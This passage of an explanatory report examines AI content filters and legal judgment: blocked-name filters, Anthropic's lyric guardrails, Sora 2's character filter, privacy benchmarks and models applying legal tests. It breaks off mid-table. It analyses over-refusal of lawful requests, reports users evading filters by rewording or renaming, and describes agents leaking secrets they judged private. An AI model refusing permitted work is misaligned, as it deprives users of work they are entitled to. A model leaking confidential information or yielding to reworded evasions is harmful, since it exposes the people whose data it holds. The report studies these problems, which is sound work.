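Suppose 1,000 chats mention a blocked name, 100 of them are about the man who complained, and 5 of those would repeat the false story about him. The filter stops those 5 but also ends the other 995, which are harmless. It also misses any version of the story that identifies him by his job instead of his name.

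Search delisting is much more precise than ChatGPT's filter. Delisting hides a single link, so other people with the same name keep their results, and Google rarely grants it to politicians. ChatGPT's filter withheld everything about an elected mayor, including the fact that he had exposed bribery.

OpenAI had a technical reason for using such a crude filter. A language model has no single entry that its makers can delete or correct, the way a search engine can remove a link. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could block it only by blocking everything about him. A list of blocked names takes minutes to write and works immediately, even if nobody knows why the model makes the mistake.

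### The lyric guardrails in *Concord v. Anthropic*

Anthropic's filter addresses the request for song lyrics more directly. Concord, Universal Music and other music publishers sued the company in October 2023 over the lyrics to 500 songs (later 499). They alleged that it had trained Claude on the lyrics and that Claude reproduced them for users. They also asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would apply until the case was decided. According to a court declaration by Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan (2024), they wanted the order to make Anthropic keep its current guardrails against lyrics and to ban it from training future models on them.

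The two sides settled the first request themselves. Judge Eumi Lee signed Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025) on 2 January 2025. Under this agreement:

1. Anthropic must keep its existing guardrails and apply consistent ones to the text going into and coming out of new models and products.
2. It may change them as long as the changes do not "materially diminish" how well they work.
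3. The publishers can notify Anthropic whenever they think the guardrails are failing. Anthropic must investigate and reply in detail, stating either how it will fix the problem or that it does not intend to.
4. The publishers can still ask the court to step in, and the court can enforce the agreement.

In a statement that Music Business Worldwide published, Universal described the agreement as "effectively acknowledging the merits" of its claims about Claude's outputs. The agreement expressly rules out treating it as an admission of liability.

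The agreement does not describe how the guardrails detect lyrics. They are meant to stop Claude from reproducing known songs, so the obvious proxy is how closely its text overlaps with them. Measuring overlap is a reasonable way to catch someone who wants the whole song for free, but it works less well for quotations. The publishers cite a Supreme Court case, *Harper & Row v. The Nation*, in which copying 300 words from a manuscript of more than 200,000, less than 0.15 percent of the work, was not fair use. A critic who quotes 60 words of a 240-word song to analyse them takes 25 percent and may well be within the law. A filter that blocked anything over 1 percent would allow the infringing copy and block the critic's quotation.

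Nobody in the negotiations represented users who want to quote lyrics lawfully. The publishers can report any output that reproduces their lyrics "in whole or in part", but the agreement has no procedure for a critic whom Claude wrongly refuses. The agreement could also make the filter harder to narrow. If Anthropic let Claude quote a verse for anyone who claimed to be a critic, some people would lie, and the publishers could argue that the guardrails now worked less well.

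Anthropic says the guardrails exist because it never wanted Claude to reproduce lyrics. It called past failures "a 'bug,' not a 'feature'", according to TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies (Updated)*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a legal reason, testifying that models "shouldn't output copyrighted content" because it is against the law. This overstates copyright law, since fair use allows some verbatim copying, but the policy is easy to turn into software.

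The agreement left the court to decide whether Anthropic may train on the lyrics and whether it is liable for lyrics Claude has already produced. Lee refused to ban the training in March 2025, finding that money could make up for any harm. She also dismissed the claims that Anthropic was responsible for infringement by its users, but let the publishers try again. The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025) explains that the publishers had not shown that any users had obtained copies of the lyrics, or that Anthropic knew or should have known about it.

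The publishers revived those claims partly by arguing that Anthropic used its guardrails to analyse prompts and responses, which would have alerted it to Claude's copying. In October 2025 Lee accepted this as enough for the claims to proceed, Loeb & Loeb reports. The publishers tried to drop the claims in April 2026, so the court may never decide whether the guardrails gave Anthropic that knowledge.

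The remaining dispute over outputs is about who did the copying. Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) alleges that Claude produced exact or nearly exact lyrics for all 499 songs when asked directly, and sometimes produced lyrics without being asked for them. The publishers therefore think it would be unfair to hold users responsible. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), Anthropic replies that whoever writes the prompt is the direct infringer, and that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the outputs.

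None of this shows how often the guardrails fail in ordinary use. The publishers went looking for lyrics, so their success rate does not apply to other users. *Concord Music, Anthropic spar over meaning of court's discovery ruling* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025) mentions that the evidence in the case includes a sample of 5 million prompts and outputs. If the sample is representative, it could help show how often the guardrails fail. But estimating false refusals would also require reviewing the refused requests and finding out what the users wanted the lyrics for.

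EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026) reports that Lee heard arguments on 21 October 2026 but did not rule. She suggested that AI-generated "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. The publishers regard them as unlicensed commercial remixes. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at another hearing later that month, Lee called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of outputs at issue. Until she or a higher court rules, a filter has to block mash-ups or let them through even though nobody can be sure how they should be labeled.

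### Sora 2 and other people's characters

OpenAI changed its copyright policy for Sora 2, its video generator, within days of launching it on 30 September 2025. At first, users could make videos of copyrighted characters unless the owner had opted out. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, warned that this policy would expose OpenAI to lawsuits in some cases, according to The Economic Times' *OpenAI launches Sora 2, an AI video app to rival TikTok* (2025). Copyright owners in the United States generally don't have to object in advance to keep their rights.

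Users soon filled the app with videos of SpongeBob in a Nazi uniform and Pikachu committing crimes. On 3 October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that rightsholders would get more detailed control over characters, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness". Sora already required people's consent before putting their faces in a video. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big film studios, responded that OpenAI, not the studios, was responsible for preventing infringement.

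Altman said that OpenAI was responding to feedback from users, rightsholders and others. He also had a commercial reason to win rightsholders' support. eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2* reports that he hoped to share revenue with those who allowed the use of their characters, and claimed that many were excited about "interactive fan fiction". Blocking outputs may have been the easiest way to give them control. eWeek's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* suggests that blocking may be simpler than removing characters from training data afterwards.

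A permission system can replace a hard legal question with a simple lookup. Software can check whether Nintendo has approved the use of Pikachu, much as a website can check for California's opt-out signal. But someone still has to recognise Pikachu in a prompt or a video, and permission is the wrong test for uses that don't need it. A parody can be fair use even if the owner objects to it, and owners rarely license parodies that mock them.

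Requiring permission also makes little sense for a character that nobody owns. About a week after the launch, 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2's New Guardrails* reported that Sora refused prompts for Steamboat Willie, Winnie the Pooh and Dracula visiting Paris, with a warning that the content might violate its guardrails on "similarity to third-party content". Bram Stoker published *Dracula* in 1897, and nobody now owns the character in his novel. Under a strict opt-in policy, he would stay blocked until someone at OpenAI added him to a list of exceptions.

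Winnie the Pooh is a harder case because the original 1926 book is out of copyright in the United States, but Disney's later film version is not. A prompt that only names Winnie the Pooh doesn't show which version the user wants, and a model trained on many pictures of Disney's might well draw that one. OpenAI could avoid some false refusals by checking the finished video instead of the prompt, but this would cost more because it would have to generate each video first.

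The filter also let through some of what it was supposed to stop. Creative Bloq reported that some users found Sora practically useless because of the constant warnings, while others got around the filter by changing a character's name or using unofficial images. A filter that compares names is easy to evade, and one that compares pictures can mistake a parody for a copy. The reports are anecdotes from the first weeks, so they show that the filter wrongly blocked some requests and wrongly allowed others, but not how often it did either.

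### Why liability favours broad filters

A company has good financial reasons to refuse too many requests if a missed violation can lead to a lawsuit and a false refusal only annoys a user. Suppose that, for the invented classifier from the first section, with its 900 lawful requests and 100 unlawful ones, each missed violation costs the company $1,000 in expected legal bills. Suppose also that each false refusal costs $100 in total, of which the company loses $1 in business and the user loses the other $99.

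| Refuse at a score of | False refusals | Missed violations | Cost to the company | Total cost, including users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 9 | 60 | $60,009 | $60,900 |
| 0.5 or more | 90 | 20 | $20,090 | $29,000 |
| 0.2 or more | 270 | 5 | $5,270 | $32,000 |

The company saves the most by choosing 0.2, but 0.5 would be better for everyone taken together. A company can choose 0.2 simply because it ignores losses that fall on others, without being careless or hostile to fair use.

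US copyright law increases the imbalance. Owners who registered their works in time can ask for statutory damages instead of proving their losses. These are usually $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 499 songs, the maximum is about $75 million. Some of the same publishers filed a second suit against Anthropic over more than 20,000 songs. That suit is reported to be worth $3 billion, which equals $150,000 for each of 20,000 songs. A judge dismissed the lyric claims in that suit in early November 2026 but allowed the publishers to amend them, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

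Statutory damages are counted per work, not per copy, so a filter has to be nearly perfect to reduce them much. If Claude reproduces each of 499 songs 100 times and a better filter cuts that to once each, the filter prevents 99 percent of the copying, but 499 works are still infringed, although a court might award less for each. The October 2025 ruling in *Concord* adds another reason to block doubtful cases, because a company that flags an output as a possible copy and releases it anyway may be creating evidence that it knew about the infringement.

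Companies rarely face a comparable legal risk for false refusals. German law makes large platforms keep many disputed uploads online and gives users a complaints procedure, but a chatbot user in the United States generally has no right to an answer. The main pressure to fix false refusals comes from customers and the press. OpenAI unblocked the name "David Mayer" within days of the publicity, while less publicized blocks lasted longer.

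OpenAI launched Sora with a permissive policy despite the obvious legal risk, so liability does not fully explain how companies set their filters. Familiar characters were among the app's most popular features, and it quickly reached the top of the App Store charts. A false refusal there hurt OpenAI more than a missing verse or name does, since it could drive away new users of a product competing for attention. OpenAI tightened the filter once the risk of lawsuits became harder to ignore.

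Asking users about their purpose could reduce both kinds of error, but it may give the company little legal protection. If a man tells a chatbot that he is a critic and then prints the verse on mugs, his lie does not necessarily protect the company, because direct copyright infringement does not require intent. If he admits that he wants to sell mugs, the company then knows how he plans to use the verse. Refusing everyone avoids both problems, and the company loses only the critics' goodwill.

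## Tests of whether language models can judge privacy in context

ChatGPT's list of blocked names and Llama Guard's privacy category both depend on what an answer contains, not on who will receive it. Under contextual integrity, a theory Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004, the recipient can matter as much as the content. The theory defines privacy as the flow of information in keeping with the norms of its context, so patients keep their privacy when they tell a doctor about an illness, even though they give up some secrecy.

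Since 2023, researchers have used the theory to test language models. Recent models usually give the expected answer when asked whether a disclosure is appropriate. They are worse at identifying disclosures that the law prohibits, and when acting as agents, they sometimes reveal information that they would have advised against revealing.

### The five parameters of a disclosure

The theory describes a flow of information by its subject, sender, recipient, type of information and transmission principle. The subject is the person the information is about. The transmission principle is the condition on which the sender passes it on, such as consent, confidentiality or a legal duty. If a family doctor reveals that a patient has epilepsy, the patient is the subject, the doctor is the sender and the diagnosis is the type of information.

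| Parameter | Appropriate disclosure | Inappropriate disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The patient | The patient |
| Sender | Her family doctor | Her family doctor |
| Recipient | The neurologist treating her | Her employer |
| Type of information | Epilepsy diagnosis | Epilepsy diagnosis |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, without asking her first | In confidence, without asking her first |

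Suppose a doctor shares a patient's medical information with another doctor in one case and with her employer in another. Only the recipient differs. Most patients expect their doctors to talk to each other, and HIPAA, the US health privacy law, generally lets doctors share records for treatment. If the doctor told her employer, she could lose her job, and HIPAA generally requires her written permission for that disclosure. Changing the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which information is shared, could make it appropriate to tell the employer, for instance if she had asked the doctor to explain why she can't drive a forklift.

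The recipient's role matters as well as their identity. If the neurologist also owned a flat that she wanted to rent, he should not consider her diagnosis when acting as a landlord.

A filter that only looks for medical information treats all these cases alike. Some scholars have given up on categories such as "sensitive data" because they think AI may soon be able to infer anything about a person from any data. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) argue that such claims about AI are exaggerated and that the type of information still matters. But they agree that judging whether a disclosure is appropriate also requires the other parameters.

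### Four tests and the source of their labels

*Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) introduced ConfAIde, a set of invented scenarios of increasing complexity. CI-Bench (2024) contains many more invented scenarios. *GoldCoin* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained models on cases generated from the clauses of HIPAA, then tested the models on real court cases. *PrivaCI-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reused those court cases and added material on the GDPR, the EU's AI Act and US civil liberties.

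| Test | Size | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| ConfAIde | 10 types of information, 98 short descriptions, 270 stories, 20 meeting transcripts | Five crowd workers per item; the researchers themselves for the meetings |
| CI-Bench | 44,100 dialogues and emails | Some of its authors |
| GoldCoin | 309 generated cases for training; 214 real cases for testing, half of them unrelated to HIPAA | The HIPAA clause behind each generated case; court decisions for the real ones |
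| PrivaCI-Bench | More than 6,300 cases | Court and regulatory decisions, company privacy policies, and a questionnaire about the AI Act |

The early results are now mostly of historical interest. In ConfAIde's meeting transcripts, colleagues discuss a secret about someone, such as a health problem or a surprise party, before that person joins the call. The model must then summarize the meeting for everyone. GPT-4 revealed the secret in 39 percent of its summaries and ChatGPT in 57 percent, although both were instructed to protect privacy. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) reports that models tested on CI-Bench could follow the context but struggled when a conversation covered several topics or moved between contexts.

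Few privacy rulings are public, so GoldCoin used GPT-4 to write one story for each of 269 HIPAA clauses that permit a disclosure and 40 that forbid one. Two experts reviewed the stories and agreed with the legal outcome in 99 percent of them. Fan and colleagues then trained four small models on the stories, and these did 8 to 18 percent better at spotting violations in real cases than models trained in other ways. Statutes can therefore supply some useful labels, at least where a clause is specific enough to turn into a story with a clear answer.

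The GDPR part of PrivaCI-Bench is harder to interpret. GPT-4o mini got 92 percent of it right in early 2025, but 2,462 of the 3,137 cases are violations, so a model that always answered "prohibited" would have scored 78 percent. The violations came from real enforcement cases, while the lawful examples came mostly from large companies' privacy policies. A model could therefore do well just by distinguishing accounts of disputes from companies' descriptions of their own practices. Li and colleagues assumed the policies were lawful because companies write them carefully, but no court had approved them.

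### Results for newer models

*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, on the 214 HIPAA cases. Their makers have since replaced some of these models too. GPT-5.4-mini was the most accurate, answering 87.8 percent of the cases correctly. This is about the same as DeepSeek R1's 89 percent in early 2025, although the instructions were different.

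Only 20 of the 214 cases involved a prohibited disclosure, and GPT-5.4-mini permitted 11 of them. A model that permitted all 20 and judged every other case correctly would have scored 90.7 percent, higher than GPT-5.4-mini's score. With so few prohibited cases, GPT-5.4-mini's true rate of missed violations could plausibly be from about 32 to 77 percent. Even 32 percent would be too high for a hospital that wanted to let the model release records without review.

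A test with equal numbers of appropriate and inappropriate disclosures avoids this problem. *MPCI-Bench* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) contains 1,026 pairs of cases, each pair based on one photograph that a person might appropriately share in one situation but not in the other. It presents each case first as a short description, then as a story in which sharing the photo would help with a task, and finally as a record of an AI agent's work on that task.

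| Accuracy | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Short description | 96.0% | 97.3% |
| Story | 83.8% | 93.7% |
| Record of an agent's work | 88.5% | 89.7% |

The two models made different kinds of mistakes. On the stories, GPT-4o rejected 30 percent of the appropriate disclosures and approved only about 2 percent of the inappropriate ones. On the agent records, GPT-5 rejected only 4 percent of the appropriate disclosures but approved about 16 percent of the inappropriate ones. A clinic and a photo-sharing app might reasonably prefer different models, even if the two were equally accurate overall.

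GPT-4o also helped write the scenarios and their labels, and people checked only 50 of the stories. The scores therefore partly measure how often a model agrees with GPT-4o.

### The same disclosure in different words

A language model's answer about whether a nurse may see a record might depend on how she phrases the request, even though the phrasing shouldn't matter. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, describe experiments in which models judged the same disclosure differently after someone paraphrased the question or reordered the answer options. They reviewed nine earlier projects that applied contextual integrity to language models, and none had tested for this.

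Hussain and colleagues gave eight open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families scenarios about information that concerns several people at once, such as a group photo or a contact list. They asked each question in five wordings, and the answers depended heavily on the wording. Newer models may be more consistent.

This matters more when users can keep trying. Suppose a model refuses to give out an address for 90 percent of the ways a user might ask. If a stalker tries five wordings, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of working, he gets the address with a probability of

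1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu suggest asking the model the same question in several wordings and accepting an answer only if most of the wordings produce it. This would reduce random variation, but it would not remove a mistake that the model makes with every wording.

### When an agent makes the disclosure itself

An AI agent that handles someone's email has to decide what to reveal while doing another task. *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models that can identify a bad disclosure also avoid making it. In one of its 493 cases, a man asks an agent to help him email his manager, and the agent learns from his calendar that he is talking to other companies about a new job. The researchers first asked the model whether it would be acceptable to share this with the manager, then had it write the email.

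The cases came from US privacy regulations, research on vulnerable groups, and crowd workers, and at least two of three annotators had to agree that each one was a violation. GPT-4 did well on the questions. But even with instructions to protect privacy, it leaked sensitive information in 26 percent of its messages, and Llama 3 70B in 39 percent.

ConfAIde had found a larger gap in 2023. When asked a yes-or-no question, ChatGPT wrongly approved of sharing a friend's secret in 4 percent of scenarios. When it had to write what a character would say, at least one of its ten attempts revealed the secret in 93 percent of scenarios. In many of the failures that Mireshghallah and colleagues examined, it mentioned the importance of privacy and then revealed the secret.

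The right answer to every PrivacyLens question is "No", so a model that objected to everything would score 100 percent. Wang and Zhang used paired cases, which rule out this explanation for a high score, and they also found a gap between judgment and action. GPT-4o correctly judged 88.5 percent of their agent records, but when it had to finish the tasks itself, it leaked the sensitive photo in 90 percent of the inappropriate cases and sensitive text in 44 percent, while GPT-5 was more balanced.

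*Privacy in Action* (2025) reports the same gap, especially in tasks with many steps. It also presents a tool that applies contextual integrity while an agent is working. The tool cut leaks by more than 75 percent without making agents worse at their tasks. That would bring a leak rate of 26 percent down to about 6 percent, at which an agent that sends hundreds of messages could still leak something every week.

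Tests that stop after one message may also underestimate leaks. In *Say Something Else*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and five other models write messages for users who wanted to keep something private. A simulated recipient then asked two ordinary follow-up questions. After these questions, the share of secrets that a reader could guess exactly rose by an average of 11.8 percentage points when the models gave vague answers, but by only 3.9 points when they gave a plausible false reason. Giving a false reason means lying for the user, though, which could cause serious trouble in a housing application, for example.

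### Whether the tests use the right norms

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object that these tests don't measure privacy as the theory defines it. All nine projects they reviewed, including ConfAIde, CI-Bench, GoldCoin and PrivacyLens, used laws, surveys or the researchers' own opinions in place of social norms. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate their privacy. Surveys can also make a legitimate practice look like a violation. Many patients may dislike the rule that doctors must report certain diseases to the authorities, but the rule serves public health.

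None of the projects asked whether the norms themselves were justified either. Under the theory, when a new practice breaks an old norm, the analyst considers who gains and who loses, how the practice affects values such as fairness and democracy, and whether it serves the purposes of its context, such as healing patients. A company that wanted to send patients' records to an AI diagnostic tool would have to go through these steps, whereas a test based on existing norms might simply mark the disclosure as a violation.

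Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) add in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* that such projects fix their norms in advance and so struggle to keep up as society changes. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu are less worried about this because they accept that any analysis has to start from a snapshot of current norms. *Capable but Careless* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, concedes that its labels may not suit every culture, organisation or user, and warns against treating its leak rates as estimates of real-world harm.

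The objection is weaker when a company only wants to know whether a disclosure is lawful, because a statute or a ruling is then the right source of labels. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu themselves accept using the five parameters to check legal compliance, as long as nobody presents the result as a full assessment of privacy. The objection is stronger against labels from crowd workers, whose opinions are not law and may not reflect a settled norm.

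Legal labels still go out of date when the law or the facts change, as with the builder whose old conviction became relevant again when he ran for mayor. Ganesh and colleagues recommend testing and deploying models for particular uses instead of looking for one privacy tool that works everywhere. A separate chatbot for hospital staff, for example, would at least have some information about who was asking and why.

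### Using the parameters to find the missing fact

Even if a test's norms are wrong or outdated, the five parameters can show what a system would need to find out. They apply to the request "What is her address?" as follows.

| Parameter | What the system knows |
|---|---|
| Subject | The woman the user named |
| Sender | The service |
| Recipient | Unknown; it could be a lawyer or her violent former partner |
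| Type of information | Home address |
| Transmission principle | Unknown; the user has given no purpose and she has not consented |

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu say that an analysis with any parameter missing is inconclusive, so the system should not treat such a case as finished. It could ask for the missing facts or pass the request to a person.

There is some evidence that spelling out the parameters helps. When Li and colleagues gave models the correct parameters with each case, accuracy rose, especially on the HIPAA and civil liberties cases. It rose further when they added the relevant law. But they had extracted the parameters from the same case descriptions, so supplying them organised the facts better without adding new ones.

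The experiment also doesn't show that models detect when a fact is missing. Li and colleagues tested whether models could identify parameters in multiple-choice questions, and the models got about 90 percent of the easy questions and 60 percent of the hard ones right. But every question had a correct answer among its four options, so none tested whether the models could detect that the text didn't mention the recipient.

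### Privacy Conductor

Thornton and colleagues propose taking the decision away from the language model. In their system, Privacy Conductor, a "policy authority", such as the management of a clinic, decides in advance which roles may see each document and which staff are assigned to which patients. When a nurse asks the clinic's AI assistant about a patient, the system works like this:

1. It finds the documents that might answer the question, without showing them to the assistant.
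2. A gate, which is ordinary software, checks whether nurses may see each document and, if it is about a patient, whether this nurse is assigned to that patient.
3. The assistant receives only the documents that pass both checks.

The gate never reads the nurse's question, so she can't change the result by rewording it. If the gate can't confirm that she may see a document, it refuses. Thornton and colleagues tested it on an invented clinic with 105 documents and 24 people. The gate followed the policy for all 2,520 combinations of person and document, as such software should.

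They then tested whether a language model could write the policy. The models correctly judged a document's sensitivity 78 to 86 percent of the time, but their lists of who could see it were exactly right for as few as 23 percent of documents. This table shows what happened when the gate enforced some of the models' lists.

| Model that wrote the lists | Forbidden disclosures allowed (of 2,261) | Permitted disclosures refused (of 259) |
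|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 (1.8%) | 31 (12%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 64 (2.8%) | 34 (13%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 (0.4%) | 100 (39%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11 (0.5%) | 26 (10%) |

Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements, since the correct lists came from a single annotator. But the models were also inconsistent. When the researchers repeated the same labelling request five times, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 decisions changed, depending on the model. With Opus 4.8, the number of forbidden disclosures ranged from 34 to 57 across the five attempts. Taking a majority vote still left 33, and for Sonnet 5 the vote was worse than any single attempt.

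Thornton and colleagues think a more capable model wouldn't solve this, because a document's text doesn't determine who should be able to read it. A model can tell from a medical record that it contains a diagnosis, but not whether the clinic wants its billing staff to see it. They suggest having a model describe each document's contents and having someone accountable for access decide who may read it. They have not yet tested this.

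Because the gate follows a fixed rule, it can block legitimate access. A doctor covering for a sick colleague can't see the colleague's patient records until someone updates the assignments, even if the matter is urgent. The gate doesn't process the text of requests, so her explanation can't change the result. The gate also depends on the clinic knowing who its users are. A public chatbot has no list of roles for strangers, so a gate that refuses by default would refuse both the lawyer and the stalker.

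Privacy Conductor also controls only what the assistant receives, not what it does with the information afterwards. John is entitled to see his own calendar, so the gate would let his agent read it. The agent could then mention his job interviews in the email to his manager. To prevent that, the system would need to check outgoing messages too, treating the manager as the recipient.

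## Tests of language models given the legal test itself

Privacy Conductor takes the decision about access away from the language model. A company could instead give a model the relevant law and the facts of a request and let it decide. The model could then work through the four fair use factors one by one, without having to fit every request into a category like "Intellectual Property". Most experiments of this kind use legal questions with a known answer so that researchers can mark the model's responses.

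In one test, reported in *Silicon Formalism* (2026) by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago, OpenAI's GPT-5 followed the law in 100 percent of its decisions. Sixty-one US federal judges who had earlier decided the same case followed it 52 percent of the time.

### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

The judges' decisions came from an experiment that Klerman and Spamann describe in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2024). Each judge decided an invented lawsuit over a car accident in either Kansas or Nebraska. The court was in Wyoming or South Dakota, so the judge first had to choose which state's law to apply. Only one of the two states limited damages, so the choice affected how much money was at stake.

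Wyoming has a plain rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has a standard, under which courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. If both parties come from the same state and the accident happened in another, the standard usually leads courts to apply the home state's law on questions such as limits on damages.

| Court | Accident in | Both parties from | Law that should apply |
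|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas |
| Wyoming (rule) | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska |
| South Dakota (standard) | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas |

The researchers also made either the plaintiff or the defendant more sympathetic, which has no bearing on the choice between Kansas and Nebraska law. That made eight versions of the case, and each judge saw one.

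GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the right state in every version. Some of the other models that Posner and Saran tested made mistakes.

The judges' 52 percent is surprisingly low, since choosing between two states at random would give 50 percent. Klerman and Spamann gave them 50 minutes and realistic materials, but found at best weak evidence that the law influenced their decisions. In their own summary, included in Lutzi's blog post of the same name (2023), the researchers add that judges who should have applied the standard tended to reach the rule's answer. The judges leaned somewhat towards plaintiffs, but did not favour the more sympathetic party. In a 2021 draft, Klerman and Spamann reported that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a limit.

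GPT-5's result is good evidence that a current model can apply a known legal test to a complete set of facts. But it was tested on only one legal problem, presented as eight versions of the same lawsuit. The judges' experiment was also public years before GPT-5 came out, so the model's training data may have included descriptions of the experiment. And the researchers supplied every fact the answer depended on, whereas users who request a song lyric usually don't state their purpose.

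### When a departure from the law is discretion

Like the original experiment, Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error. Few would dispute that definition under Wyoming's rule, but South Dakota's standard tells the court to weigh several connections, including where the injury and the careless driving happened and where the parties live. A judge who gives the most weight to the place of the accident may have misunderstood the law, or may just have weighed the connections differently. Posner and Saran acknowledge that some of the judges' departures may be a legitimate use of the discretion a standard allows.

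The definition of a correct answer can change the scores a lot. Suppose 30 judges apply the standard, and 18 choose the place of the accident while 12 choose the home state. If only the home state counts as correct, the judges score 40 percent. If both answers count as defensible, they score 100 percent.

GPT-5 may have been perfectly consistent under the standard because it weighed the connections well every time, or because it had in effect turned the standard into a rule, "apply the law of the parties' home state". The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because both would lead to the same answers in all eight versions.

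An earlier experiment found a clearer difference between models and judges. For *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 federal judges had already decided. They varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o's decisions depended heavily on precedent and not on sympathy, like those of law students given the same exercise. The judges were influenced by sympathy for the defendant but not by precedent. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge, but none worked.

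Posner does not regard this as a clear win for the model. "Would you want law students to be judges?" he asked in an April 2026 lecture, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* He argued that models learn from the official reasons in judicial opinions, while real judges also rely on experience and social context. He added that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision. If so, a user contesting a refusal might rebut the stated reason without addressing the real one.

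Whether a model should ignore sympathetic facts also depends on the law. A woman's fear of her violent former partner is irrelevant to which state's law governs a car accident, but it may be the most important fact about a request for her address under the GDPR's legitimate interests test. The sympathetic facts in the two experiments were legally irrelevant, so the results don't show that a model would wrongly ignore her fear.

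### One answer where judges disagree

A company would want its model to treat identical requests alike, and GPT-5 did this better than the judges. But when the law allows more than one answer, a consistent model removes the variation between judges. Schwartz (2026) calls this "discretion flattening" in *The Art of Judging in the Era of AI* and points out that it can happen even if the AI makes no mistakes.

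Suppose 100 courts heard the same close fair use case, and 60 ruled for the user and 40 for the copyright owner. A model that always gives the majority's answer would rule for the user all 100 times. This has the benefit of treating everyone equally, but nobody could tell from the results that the law was unsettled, and a higher court would have no conflicting decisions to resolve.

*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 110 US Supreme Court cases, each with one majority opinion and one dissent. Each model received the facts and the central yes-or-no question from each case. On average, the models gave the majority's answer 91 percent of the time, from 77 percent for Qwen3.7-Flash to 97 percent for Claude Opus 5. The cases all date from 2025 or earlier, so the models may have reproduced outcomes from their training data instead of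 working them out.

The models could also reach the opposite answer when given a dissenting judge's legal philosophy. Zheng and colleagues described a judge's philosophy without naming the judge, including views on how much moral principles should count in deciding what the law is, and asked the models to predict the judge's answer. With the description, accuracy fell from 91 to 83 percent for judges in the majority but rose from 9 to 41 percent for dissenting judges. A company that writes instructions for a legal model may therefore be choosing a legal philosophy, perhaps without noticing.

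People also find these philosophies hard to identify. Three annotators with legal training labeled the philosophical leanings in each opinion. Any two of them agreed on 69 percent of the labels, compared with about 41 percent expected by chance. The best models agreed with the annotators almost as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

A company also makes a legal choice when it picks a model. Lawyers have long argued over whether a contract is a promise that people ought to keep or an option to perform or pay damages. Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, argues that this debate now extends to language models, so choosing one is itself "an exercise of legal judgment". Rizner works for Filevine, which sells legal software, but the point holds for any two models that give different answers on unsettled law.

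Some critics would object even to a model that always matched the best human judges. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), which responds to proposals to use language models to interpret contracts and statutes, argues that producing the right words is not enough to make a legal interpretation legitimate. This objection matters most for courts. A chatbot company deciding whether to print a verse is only guessing what a court would say, and a good guess is useful even if it has no legal authority.

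### Choosing a picture for a hiking website

AI agents make copyright decisions when they choose material for a website or a T-shirt. *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tested 11 models on such decisions, using 200 photographs. Half were public-domain pictures from the US National Park Service, and half were copyrighted pictures from DepositPhotos, a commercial stock library. The researchers paired photographs of similar subject and quality and removed any with visible watermarks, so that an agent could not identify the copyrighted ones by looking.

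Each picture had a small metadata file attached, which contained either a 2025 copyright notice or a statement that the picture was a US government work in the public domain. An agent could open this file before choosing a picture for a hiking website, a line of merchandise or a presentation to investors.

Each task came in four wordings. The first was neutral and did not mention copyright, the second included an instruction to comply with US copyright law, and the third described the job as urgent. The fourth also described the job as urgent, and included an instruction not to worry about whether the user had the right to use the picture. The researchers ran each combination of model, task and wording 240 times and counted a violation whenever an agent chose a copyrighted picture. They also gave the tasks to 176 people without legal training. The results are averages over the three tasks.

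| | Neutral | Told to follow copyright law | Urgent | Told not to worry about rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
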